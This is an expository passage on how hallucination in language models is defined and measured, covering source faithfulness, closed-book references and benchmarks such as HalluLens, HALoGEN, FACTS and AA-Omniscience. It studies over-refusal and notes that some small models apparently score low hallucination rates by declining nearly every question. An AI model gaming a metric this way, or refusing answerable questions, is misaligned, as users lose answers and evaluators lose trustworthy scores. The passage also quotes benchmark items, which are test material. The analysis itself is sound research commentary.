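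The hotel study shows how a company can measure this. Of the 60 marked passages, 13 had a low business impact, meaning guests were unlikely to complain, and 13 had a medium impact, meaning guests might complain but wouldn't ask for money back. Only 2 were likely to lead to a demand for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation. Knowing about those 2 passages is more useful to trivago than knowing that workers marked something in 42% of highlights.

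Researchers can also record disagreement instead of forcing a single verdict. In one study, 30 people judged each highlight in an older set of 120, and the researchers kept only the judgments of the 19 to 22 who passed an attention check. Each highlight's score was the percentage of these people who saw an error. Nearly everyone noticed blatant errors, but they disagreed about subtle ones, such as whether "pool" meant a swimming pool or a pool table. This method suits borderline inferences because a highlight that misleads a third of readers gets a different score from one that misleads nobody. But it takes about twenty careful readers per sentence, which is too expensive for most projects.

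A cheaper option is to have a language model grade each text on a scale, as Jing and colleagues did, from 1 ("highly unfaithful") to 5 ("highly faithful"). GPT-4 was the best of the models they tried, but some of the others graded unreliably. Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest grade to a correct description partly because it had "all-inclusive atmosphere" where the source had "all inclusive". Claude 3 Haiku gave the highest grade to a sentence that described several changes to a reservation when there had been none. The scale also measures how much of a text is unsupported, not how much harm it could do, so a long medical summary with one invented allergy could get a better grade than a hotel advertisement with many unsupported but harmless adjectives.

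## What can a statement be accurate to when there is no source?

In closed-book generation, the model is given a question but there is no source to compare its answer with. Suppose it is asked "What kind of food does x serve, and is it expensive?" and answers that x is an affordable Italian restaurant. Two ways of still defining accuracy as faithfulness fail for opposite reasons: treating the missing source as an empty one, and treating all of the model's training data as the source.

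### An empty source

An empty source contains no facts, so Dušek and Kasner's two checks give these results:

- Does the source entail the text? Nothing could make an empty source false, so it entails only statements that nothing could make false. These are tautologies, such as "x is Italian or not". Any sentence that gives the reader information fails the check and counts as a hallucination.
- Does the text entail the source? The source contains nothing that a text could leave out, so every text passes and omission is impossible.

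"x is an affordable Italian restaurant" is therefore a hallucination even if it is true. A model can get a perfect score only by writing tautologies or nothing. Taken literally, even "I don't know" is a hallucination, because it is a claim about the model that an empty source doesn't entail. Yet Schmidtová's proposal recommends this answer to a person who doesn't know.

Maynez and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 without the logic, writing that open-ended generation, in which a model continues a text naturally, "requires the model to hallucinate text". Researchers in that field had therefore concentrated on making the output less dull and repetitive. This is reasonable for stories, where the model is supposed to invent things. But when a user asks about a restaurant's prices, the model has just as little to be faithful to, and the user wants a true answer.

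The prompt does contain a little information. The question about x suggests that x serves food, so an answer that describes x as a bank would conflict with it. But a question can't support its own answer, since a user who already had the answer would have no reason to ask.

### The training data as the source

In a footnote, van Deemter considers treating all the data that determine a model's response as its input, and points out that such an input tends to contradict itself. Atanasova (2024), in the conference keynote *Facts Unveiled*, illustrates this with the question of which team has won the most football World Cups. A model answering from memory might say Brazil, with five titles, or Italy, with four. She attributes such conflicts to contradictory training data, which can include outdated facts, misinformation and disputed matters.

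In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one web page describes x as cheap and another denies it:

1. x is cheap. (This comes from one page.)
2. Therefore x is cheap or x is Norwegian. (An "or" statement is true if either half is.)
3. x is not cheap. (This comes from the other page.)
4. Therefore x is Norwegian.

The same steps work with any statement in place of "x is Norwegian", so the training data entail every text and nothing is a hallucination. However, every sensible text omits something, because a text that entailed both pages would contradict itself.

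| | Empty source | Contradictory source |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source entail the text? | Only if the text is a tautology | Always |
| Does the text entail the source? | Always | Only if the text contradicts itself |
| Verdict on "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Omission |

Some contradictions disappear if each statement has a date, since x can be cheap in 2019 and expensive in 2026. But contradictions caused by mistakes and disputes remain, and a single contradiction in the data, on any subject, is enough for the argument.

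Van Deemter mentions paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything, but he warns that they would complicate the idea of an output following from its input. Many of these logics reject the inference in step 4, which people use all the time. For example, someone who learns that a restaurant is in Soho or Camden, and then that it isn't in Soho, concludes that it is in Camden.

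### Four possible references

A closed-book statement therefore needs a reference other than a source in the old sense. Researchers have used four, often in combination.

Without a source, a statement can most obviously be accurate to the world, which means that it is true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) applies this standard to what it calls factuality hallucinations, statements that conflict with real-world facts or that nobody can verify. Van Deemter also thinks we have to judge an open-ended answer by whether it is true, and perhaps by whether it is informative enough. He doubts that we can always judge truth, since people disagree about what is objectively true in a political essay, for example.

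A statement can also be accurate to the prompt or to the model's own earlier statements. Van Deemter describes a scheme by Zhang and colleagues in which an output is "input-conflicting" if it deviates from the prompt, "context-conflicting" if it disagrees with something the model wrote earlier, and "fact-conflicting" if it disagrees with world knowledge. Only the last kind requires world knowledge to detect. If an answer describes x as Italian in one paragraph and Norwegian in the next, a reader who assumes that x has one cuisine can tell that there is an error without knowing which paragraph contains it. But this check misses any invention that the model does not later contradict.

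The training data can also serve as the reference, provided that a contradiction in it doesn't entail every statement, as it would in classical logic. *HalluLens*, by Yejin Bang and colleagues, doesn't count output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if other parts contradict it. Under this rule, the contradictory pages about x support both "cheap" and "not cheap", but not "Norwegian".

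Finally, one can compare a statement with the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, use this comparison to detect factual errors without looking anything up. After a model has written a passage about some person or thing, they remove the name, turn the rest into a question, and ask the model who or what it describes. If the model gives the original name, they conclude that the information is stored in the model and is not a hallucination. This assumes that what a model has stored is true. A passage that repeats a common myth about a historical figure could pass if the model had stored the myth.

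These references are easy to mix up. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, puts two of them into one formula, in which a response y is a hallucination if

p_v(y | x_input, x_external, f) < ε

Here f is the model, v checks the response against the input, external knowledge, or both, and ε is a threshold for the resulting probability. The formula doesn't specify the result when the input and external knowledge conflict, for example when a model faithfully summarizes an article that contains a wrong date.

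### From "unsupported" to "false"

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers introduced it for translations unrelated to the original sentence, which they could provoke by changing that sentence. The word then spread to descriptions of tables and to summaries, where it meant content that the source didn't support. Neither use depended on whether the text was true. The year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith was correct, but it was a hallucination in the second sense because the source didn't support it.

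By 2023, many researchers used "hallucination" to mean a falsehood. Yang and colleagues explain this by noting, as Maynez and colleagues did, that true additions can be helpful. Maynez and colleagues concluded that some hallucinations were acceptable, but Yang and colleagues report that recent work on large language models doesn't call such additions hallucinations and uses the word only for false statements and fabrications that nobody can verify.

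The change also suited the chatbots people had begun to use. A chatbot that answers from memory has no source, so "unsupported by the source" would describe all of its answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, write that "hallucination" has been "reimagined" to include any deviation from factual reality. They also note that researchers sometimes use "hallucination" and "factuality" interchangeably, although the concepts are distinct.

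*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows how far the meaning of "hallucination" has moved. It includes instructions for a language model that judges answers to general questions by comparing them with a reference answer. The judge should report a hallucination only if the answer explicitly contradicts the reference. Correct details missing from the reference don't count as hallucinations, and neither do answers that are wrong but vague. Under the definition that Maynez and colleagues gave their annotators, any content absent from the source was a hallucination.

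Even researchers who judge statements against facts about the world disagree about what counts as an error. Yang and colleagues count a passage as non-factual if it contains anything unverifiable, however minor. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also lists unverifiable statements as hallucinations, along with statements that used to be true and incomplete answers to questions about a whole set of facts. The survey therefore counts omission as a type of hallucination, although the narrower definition of semantic accuracy left it out.

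### Should hallucination and factuality be separate?

Bang and colleagues object to the change. They want to use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "hallucination" only for inconsistency with what the model had access to. Their definitions are:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it.

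They illustrate the difference with questions about the Summer Olympics, asked in late 2024. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the most recent Games were in Tokyo in 2021. This is false, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so it is a factual error and not a hallucination. If the model answers "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. Finally, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination.

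"Inconsistent" has a broader meaning in these definitions than in logic, where two statements are inconsistent only if they can't both be true. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes Storyhouse, an invented Hong Kong bookshop, as known for its collection of novels. The training data don't mention Storyhouse, so nothing in them contradicts the description, but it still counts as an extrinsic hallucination because nothing supports it.

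One argument for keeping the two concepts separate is that developers need different remedies for each. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will hallucinate less, but it won't contain any more information. Newer information can correct the answer about Tokyo, but the model that answered "Cape Town" was wrong even though its training data contained the right information.

Bang and colleagues also argue that factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and controversial, while one can define hallucination relative to the model itself. This argument is weaker because the training data are not inside the model, and few people outside the company that built it can search them. For their tests, Bang and colleagues have to assume that the training data include Wikipedia, which they use as a stand-in for those data. An encyclopedia is also one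 of the usual authorities for judging factuality, so in practice the two concepts have much the same reference.

The rule that any part of the training data can support a statement is also very permissive. Under it, if one forum post in the data recommends motor oil for toothache, a model that repeats the advice isn't hallucinating. Even a text that contradicts itself can pass if each sentence is checked separately and different web pages support different sentences. Bang and colleagues accept the first consequence, at least for controversial claims, which they don't regard as hallucinations if the training data contain evidence for them.

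Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, adopt these definitions but describe extrinsic hallucination both as a claim unsupported by "expected model knowledge" and as a claim unsupported by knowledge that the model should have encountered in training. But a model can encounter a rare fact without retaining it, so the training data may support many statements about which the model has retained nothing.

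*HalluLens* cites two earlier works for the view that hallucination and factuality are distinct, but neither draws the line in the same place. One is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, who sort outputs by whether they are factual and whether they are hallucinated:

| | Not hallucinated | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A correct answer | Asked for the capital of France, the model answers Paris and adds that it is known for the Eiffel Tower |
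| Not factual | "I don't know", or only "Neil Armstrong" when asked who landed on the moon with Apollo 11 | A complete fabrication |

Here the reference for hallucination is the prompt. Mentioning the Eiffel Tower counts as a hallucination because the user asked only for the capital, although the tower must often appear beside Paris in any large training set. By the definitions in *HalluLens*, it isn't a hallucination. The bottom left cell is also odd, because "I don't know" and "Neil Armstrong" aren't false. They are omissions, and they are in that cell because Wang, Liu and colleagues think of factuality as a model's ability to provide facts.

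The other work is a 2024 journal article by Augenstein and colleagues. In its preprint, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) call factually false statements hallucinations and list disagreement with the input and disagreement with world knowledge as two types. This is closer to the usage that Bang and colleagues want to end.

The older terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", also lack consistent definitions. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) classifies output that contradicts the training data as intrinsic, while *HalluLens* classifies it as extrinsic. Two papers could therefore examine the same answers and report opposite results about which kind is more common.

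### One definition with a variable reference

Emmy Liu, Varun Gangal and colleagues proposed a different solution in the position paper *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (December 2025, revised June 2026). They keep one definition for all tasks but require its users to specify the reference. In their opening example, a user asks where Sherlock Holmes lives, and the prompt contains a passage that gives his address as 221B Baker Street. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one working on general question answering might accept it as true.

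The definition has four components:

- The reference world, W, determines what is true for the task. Formally, it consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions and dialogue), and rules about which of these can go together. In practice it can be a document, a database or a position in a chess game.
- The view, V, is the part of the reference world that the model can see for a given input x.
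- The conflict policy, P, determines which information takes priority when sources disagree. For example, a document may override the model's memory.
- The truth function, T, labels each claim c as true, false or unknown, given W, P and x.

An output y contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

Liu and colleagues give an example of closed-book generation in which a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for his novels about alienation and surrealism. The reference world consists of real-world facts from authoritative sources, such as the Nobel announcements, and the policy is that these facts override the model's memory. The answer is right about the subjects of Murakami's novels but contains a hallucination, because Jon Fosse won the prize.

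In this example, the view is empty because the model has no document to read, but the reference world is not. An answer can therefore be accurate even though the model was given only the question. When a source exists, it is both what the model reads and what a judge compares the text with, so removing it can seem to remove both.

Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues describe the view in the Nobel example as the model's parametric memory. Calling the view empty fits their definition better. They define a view as a portion of the reference world, and the model's memory can contain claims that are false in that world, such as that Italy has won a record number of World Cups.

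### Does it cover the older definitions?

Liu and colleagues claim that their definition includes the earlier ones as special cases. This works for contradictions but not so easily for additions. If the reference world is the three-field record of x and the output is "x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant", the record neither supports nor rules out "vegetarian", so the truth function should return "unknown". Only false claims count as hallucinations, so the sentence contains none under their definition. Maynez and colleagues would have marked "vegetarian" as an extrinsic hallucination.

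In their summarization example, Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a rule that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". The article reports that TechCorp missed analysts' expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. The summary claims that TechCorp exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The first claim directly contradicts the article. But an executive can blame supply problems and praise the company in the same interview, so the article contradicts the second claim only if it leaves nothing out.

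Database researchers call this kind of rule a closed-world assumption, because anything missing from the database counts as false. Under this rule, "x is vegetarian" is a hallucination, as it is under the older definition. But if "x is vegetarian" is false, then "x is not vegetarian" is true, and a program may add that to its description. The record supports neither sentence, and both would be hallucinations under the older definition.

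There are two ways to repair the definition. One is to count a claim as a hallucination whenever the truth function returns anything other than "true". If the record is the reference world and isn't assumed to be complete, this gives the same results as the older definition. The other is to interpret each sentence of a summary as a claim about its source. If the record doesn't mention x's diet, "According to the record, x is vegetarian" and "According to the record, x is not vegetarian" are both false. This keeps Liu and colleagues' rule that only false claims count, and many readers would understand a summary this way.

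Without a source, the "unknown" label causes a different difficulty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no complete reference world exists for general questions, and recommend a limited one such as a fixed copy of Wikipedia. But Wikipedia has no article on Storyhouse, the invented bookshop, so it can't show that a description of the shop is false. If "unknown" claims don't count as hallucinations, the model's invention is accepted, but if anything missing from Wikipedia is treated as false, a true description of a small neighbourhood restaurant becomes a hallucination. The same problem appears in one of their examples, where a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million. They label this claim "unknown", although the model obviously made it up.

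The definition works best where the reference world is complete. On a chessboard, for instance, every piece is recorded, so a program can determine whether White can capture Black's queen in one move. *HalluWorld* (2026), a set of tests that accompanies the definition, uses this kind of environment. Most questions that people ask chatbots have no complete reference world.

Liu and colleagues also want "hallucination" to cover only errors that come from an incorrect picture of the world. They mean to exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. Their formal definition can't exclude these cases because it depends only on the claims in the output. The answer about Murakami is false whether the model had stored the wrong winner or was guessing. Telling these cases apart would require information about the model as well as the world.

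### Four claims and three references

Whether a claim is true and whether it is in the training data are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table gives one example of each for a model whose training data end in September 2023. The Swedish Academy announced that year's Nobel Prize in Literature in October, so the data can't include the result.

| Claim | True? | In the training data? | Judged by the world | Judged by the training data |
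|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2021. | Yes | Yes | Accurate | Accurate |
| The most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. | No | Yes | Hallucination | Accurate |
| Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. | Yes | No | Accurate | Hallucination |
| Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. | No | No | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The claims about the most recent Olympics and about Fosse are each accurate by one reference and not by the other. A user planning a talk on the Olympics needs to know that "Tokyo" is wrong, and it doesn't help them that it was right when the training data ended. The claim about Fosse is harder to judge. It is true, so repeating it will do the user no harm. But the model could only have guessed it, perhaps because Fosse had come up in earlier speculation about the prize, and a model that guesses winners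 will usually be wrong. Judging by the world is better for deciding whether to believe this answer, while judging by the training data is more useful for deciding whether to trust the next one.

The table has no column for the model's own knowledge because a claim's truth and its presence in the training data don't determine whether the model knows it. The model has almost certainly retained that Tokyo hosted the 2021 Games, because many pages mention it. If the claim were about restaurant x and appeared on only three pages, the model might have retained nothing and given the right answer by luck. When the training data conflict on a claim, the model may give different answers depending on how the user words the question, as in the World Cup example.

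The claim about Murakami could be a guess, or an answer the model gives consistently because it learned years of speculation about him as an actual win. In the second case the answer matches what the weights contain, although "belief" would be a better word than "knowledge" for something false. Judging any of the four claims by this reference requires finding out what answer, if any, the weights contain, and whether the output came from that answer or from a guess.

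## How is hallucination measured when a model answers from memory?

A tester could judge a closed-book answer against the world, the training data or the model's own knowledge, but can't inspect any of these in full. Researchers therefore collect a sample of questions with known answers, put them to a model that has no documents or search tool, and compare its replies with the answer key. In practice the key is the reference, whatever the test is meant to measure, so its source matters. It also matters how researchers score "I don't know", because a model that gave this reply to every question would make no errors.

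### Wikipedia in place of the training data

Bang and colleagues designed the three closed-book tasks in *HalluLens* to measure whether a model's answers agree with its training data, not whether they are true. Two of the tasks use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data, because a model that contradicts Wikipedia has probably contradicted something it saw in training. *HalluLens* doesn't check answers with a web search, because the results could include facts newer than the training data.

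PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A program generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train on them in advance:

1. The program sorts about 45,000 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, according to how central each page is in the network of links. Less central pages probably cover facts that are rarer in training data.
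2. It picks 500 pages from each level and one section from each page.
3. A language model writes a question that the section answers, and then, in a separate step, answers it from the section. The program drops questions that the section can't answer and questions whose answer is longer than ten words.
4. The model being tested answers without seeing the section. Llama 3.1 70B, acting as judge, decides whether it declined and, if not, whether its answer matches the key.

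Bang and colleagues checked samples and found that 97% of the answers in the key and about 96% of the judge's verdicts on correctness were right. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore mean little.

LongWiki has 250 prompts that need answers of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. They come only from the five easier levels, because models decline too many long questions about obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 405B splits each response into claims and checks each one against the most similar passages in Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that these passages support, so a true detail that Wikipedia lacks counts against the model.

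A model could get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. Checking for omissions against a source would catch this, but here there is no list of facts the answer should contain. Bang and colleagues therefore measure recall against a fixed quota of 32 supported claims. If a response makes 20 claims and Wikipedia supports 15, its precision is 75% and its recall is 15/32, or 47%. The overall score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 58%.

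NonExistentRefusal consists of questions about things that don't exist, so any information the model gives must be invented. The researchers created 8,000 of the names by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked that the results weren't in any database. Language models made up another 1,950 names for businesses, events and products, and web searches found nothing with those names. The score is the share of replies that treat the thing as real.

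The table gives results for eight of the 13 models, all from 2024, in percent:

| Model | Short questions: declined | Short questions: wrong when answered | Short questions: correct | Long answers: claims supported | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
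| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2 | 68.3 | 25.6 | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 78.1 | 18.4 | 52.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 13.2 |

GPT-4o gave the highest number of correct short answers, but Llama 3.1 405B was the least likely to be wrong when it answered. Across all questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 43% of the time and Llama about 12%, partly because Llama declined to answer more than half of them.

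Bang and colleagues call these refusals "false" because the answers are on Wikipedia, and so presumably in the training data. But a small model may have seen the flautist's name only a handful of times and retained nothing about the flautist in its weights, in which case declining is the right reply.

The results for invented names are also hard to interpret on their own. A model may reject a name because it recognizes a fake or is cautious about anything obscure. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of the invented names, but it also declined 83% of the short questions, all of which have answers. The Gemma models declined every question about an invented medicine, but they decline questions about real medicines too. As Agnimo and colleagues point out, this task measures failure to abstain and doesn't directly identify fabricated statements. It therefore counts a short reply that admits limited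 knowledge the same as a page of invented details. For example, one Claude model described the nonexistent plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently provide.

Bang and colleagues also compared their short questions with SimpleQA, an OpenAI factuality test that draws about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. The two tests ranked models similarly. So for short questions about settled facts, it makes little practical difference whether a test is described as measuring agreement with the training data or with the world.

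An answer key can also be wrong or out of date, a particular problem for tests with fixed questions. Bang and colleagues reviewed the answers marked as wrong in TruthfulQA, an older, widely used test about common misconceptions, and found that more than 200, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. For example, according to its key, recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia, but Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time after the test came out.

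### Was the mistake in the training data?

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned something false, forgot something true or made the answer up. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by searching training data for models' mistakes.

One study tested 14 models, the newest from 2024, on 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. Some tasks supply a document to summarize or simplify, while others are closed-book, so the model must answer from memory. A program splits each response into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that can be checked separately. These are single facts in a biography, imported packages in code, and titles in a list of references. The program then checks each piece against a suitable source, such as the official index of Python packages or a database of scientific papers. A model's hallucination score is the share of unsupported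 pieces in each response, averaged over the responses where it didn't decline to answer.

The scores depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 invented 4% of the packages it imported and 13% of the facts in its biographies. On yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, senators and flight connections, it was wrong 86% of the time. A single hallucination rate for GPT-4 would therefore depend mostly on the mix of tasks in the test.

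To trace the errors, Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of web text and sorted the hallucinated facts into three classes:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the incorrect fact was in the training data, or a passage there gave rise to it when taken out of context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct nor the incorrect fact was there, so the model over-generalized.

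An error can be both Type A and Type B, because the same training data can contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites' claims that he was born in Kenya.

The type of error varied by task. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was commonly in the data (Type A). Many of the nonexistent Python packages that models named also appeared in the data (Type B), from 38% for OLMo, a fully open model, to 72% for Llama 3 70B, though these percentages are based on only 25 to 73 package names per model. Models also described meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models were unlikely to have learned of the meeting from one.

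*HalluLens* doesn't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but the package names show how hard this rule is to apply. Some invented packages, such as "yourapp" and "my_class", look like placeholders from programming tutorials. Others were files inside someone's own project, packages that no longer exist, or code in another language. The documents contained these names but didn't support the claim that anyone could install Python packages with those names. A search for matching words would therefore miss hallucinations that a person reading the documents would catch.

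The tracing also involves some guesswork. Of the models examined for packages, only OLMo had public training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that the developers had probably used. Finding the correct fact there doesn't show whether the model failed to store it or stored it but failed to produce it, and finding the incorrect fact doesn't prove that it caused the error.

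### How to count a refusal

Two newer tests grade wrong answers and refusals separately. One is FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS suite. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users had shown interest in and chose those on less common topics, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Three people checked each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a fourth label for replies it can't classify.

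The other test, *AA-Omniscience*, comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had a program write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 professional topics in law, health, software and other fields. They instruct the model to answer only if it is confident. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

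Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A attempts all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. The usual measures give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 50% |
| Errors per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 50% | 20% |
| Errors per attempted answer | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 50% | 29% |
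| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience index | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 0 | 30 |

The models have the same accuracy, even though Model A gives two and a half times as many wrong answers. If only accuracy counts, guessing can't lower a model's score.

The FACTS results include a similar real pair. OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but o4-mini declined 10.5% and Claude declined 45.1%. That leaves about 69 wrong answers per 100 questions for o4-mini and 35 for Claude. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rates were closer, at 77% and 63%.

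The measures can also rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the FACTS questions and was wrong on about 16% of them, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever declined and was wrong on about 22%. GPT-5 mini does better on errors per question, but half of the answers it attempted were wrong, compared with 22% of Gemini's. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the models, yet the AA-Omniscience formula would give it a hallucination rate of about 94% on these questions because it almost always guessed when it didn't have the right answer.

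Errors per attempted answer is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received. A company that puts thousands of questions to a model may care more about errors per question, since that determines how many mistakes it will have to deal with. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and a reader who mistakes it for the chance that an answer is wrong will be badly misled.

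### Scores in late 2026

When Jackson and colleagues published their test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index, which is the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had higher accuracy, at 39% to Claude's 36%, but they guessed more often.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 led the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in early December 2026 with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, both at its maximum effort setting. The versions aren't directly comparable, but the new one is harder for most models, so the rise from 43 to 67 probably understates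 the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions. Another 9% or so of its responses were refusals or partially correct answers. Its error rate per attempted answer was therefore around 13%, and its hallucination rate by the firm's formula was around 57%.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly. But their index was no higher than 64, so they answered at most about 66% correctly. A user who switched from Fable 5.2 to one of these Gemini models would get far fewer wrong answers but would also lose at least 13 right ones in every 100 questions. That may be a good trade for legal or medical facts that nobody will check.

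A low hallucination rate alone doesn't mean much. LFM3-1.7B placed third in December with 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B led in September with 1%. Judging by their names, these models have only one or two billion parameters, too few to hold much specialist knowledge. They probably got these rates by declining to answer nearly every question.

The newest figures for FACTS Parametric are from March 2026, when Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluations, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 78.9%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 76.4% in December 2025.

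Both tests use questions selected for difficulty, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. A model that is wrong on 12% of such questions will be wrong much less often about capital cities and famous films.

### Do models that keep to a source also hallucinate less from memory?

If one underlying tendency to make things up caused both kinds of error, a model that is faithful to documents should also be reliable without them. The FACTS suite is a good place to look for this, because the same 15 models took a document test and a memory test. The table shows ten of them, in order of their document scores, with all figures in percent:

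| Model | Document test: accurate responses | Memory test: correct | Memory test: errors per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 22.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 50.4 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
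| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 41.8 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 77.1 |

The two rankings are only weakly related. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the document score and closed-book accuracy is 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Accuracy mainly measures how much a model knows, so error rates are a fairer comparison, but the correlation remains low. Ranking the models by errors per attempted answer gives 0.34, by errors per question 0.43, and by the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate 0.05. With only 15 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

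A newer model can also improve on one test and get worse on the other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory but 5 points lower when given a document.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. In the document test, two language models judge whether the source supports a response. On 320 responses, these judges agreed with human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. People had approved about 79% of the responses, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often, though it would have found no errors. Such noise tends to hide a real relation. The document score also counts evasive responses as inaccurate, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone.

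Across the 14 models in HALoGEN, the rank correlation between hallucination in summaries and hallucination in closed-book biographies is about 0.8, largely because the weakest models were bad at both. Alpaca 7B, an early open model, had no support for 70% of the facts in its summaries and 61% of those in its biographies. The nine best summarizers all had rates between 2% and 6% on summaries, but their rates on biographies ranged from 13% to 52%. For example, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B both had 3% of facts unsupported in summaries, but in biographies the rate was 13% for GPT-4 and 51% for Llama.

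Four models in *HalluLens* also have results from a separate summarization leaderboard. GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate in summaries (1.5%), followed by Llama 3.1 405B (3.9%), Llama 3.3 70B (4.0%) and Llama 3.1 8B (5.4%). The models rank in the same order for precision in LongWiki, but not for errors per attempted answer in PreciseWikiQA, where Llama 3.1 405B has the lowest rate and Llama 3.3 70B the highest. Hallucination in summaries and hallucination from memory may therefore be more closely related when both tasks call for long answers, but four models, three of them from one family, are too few to establish that.

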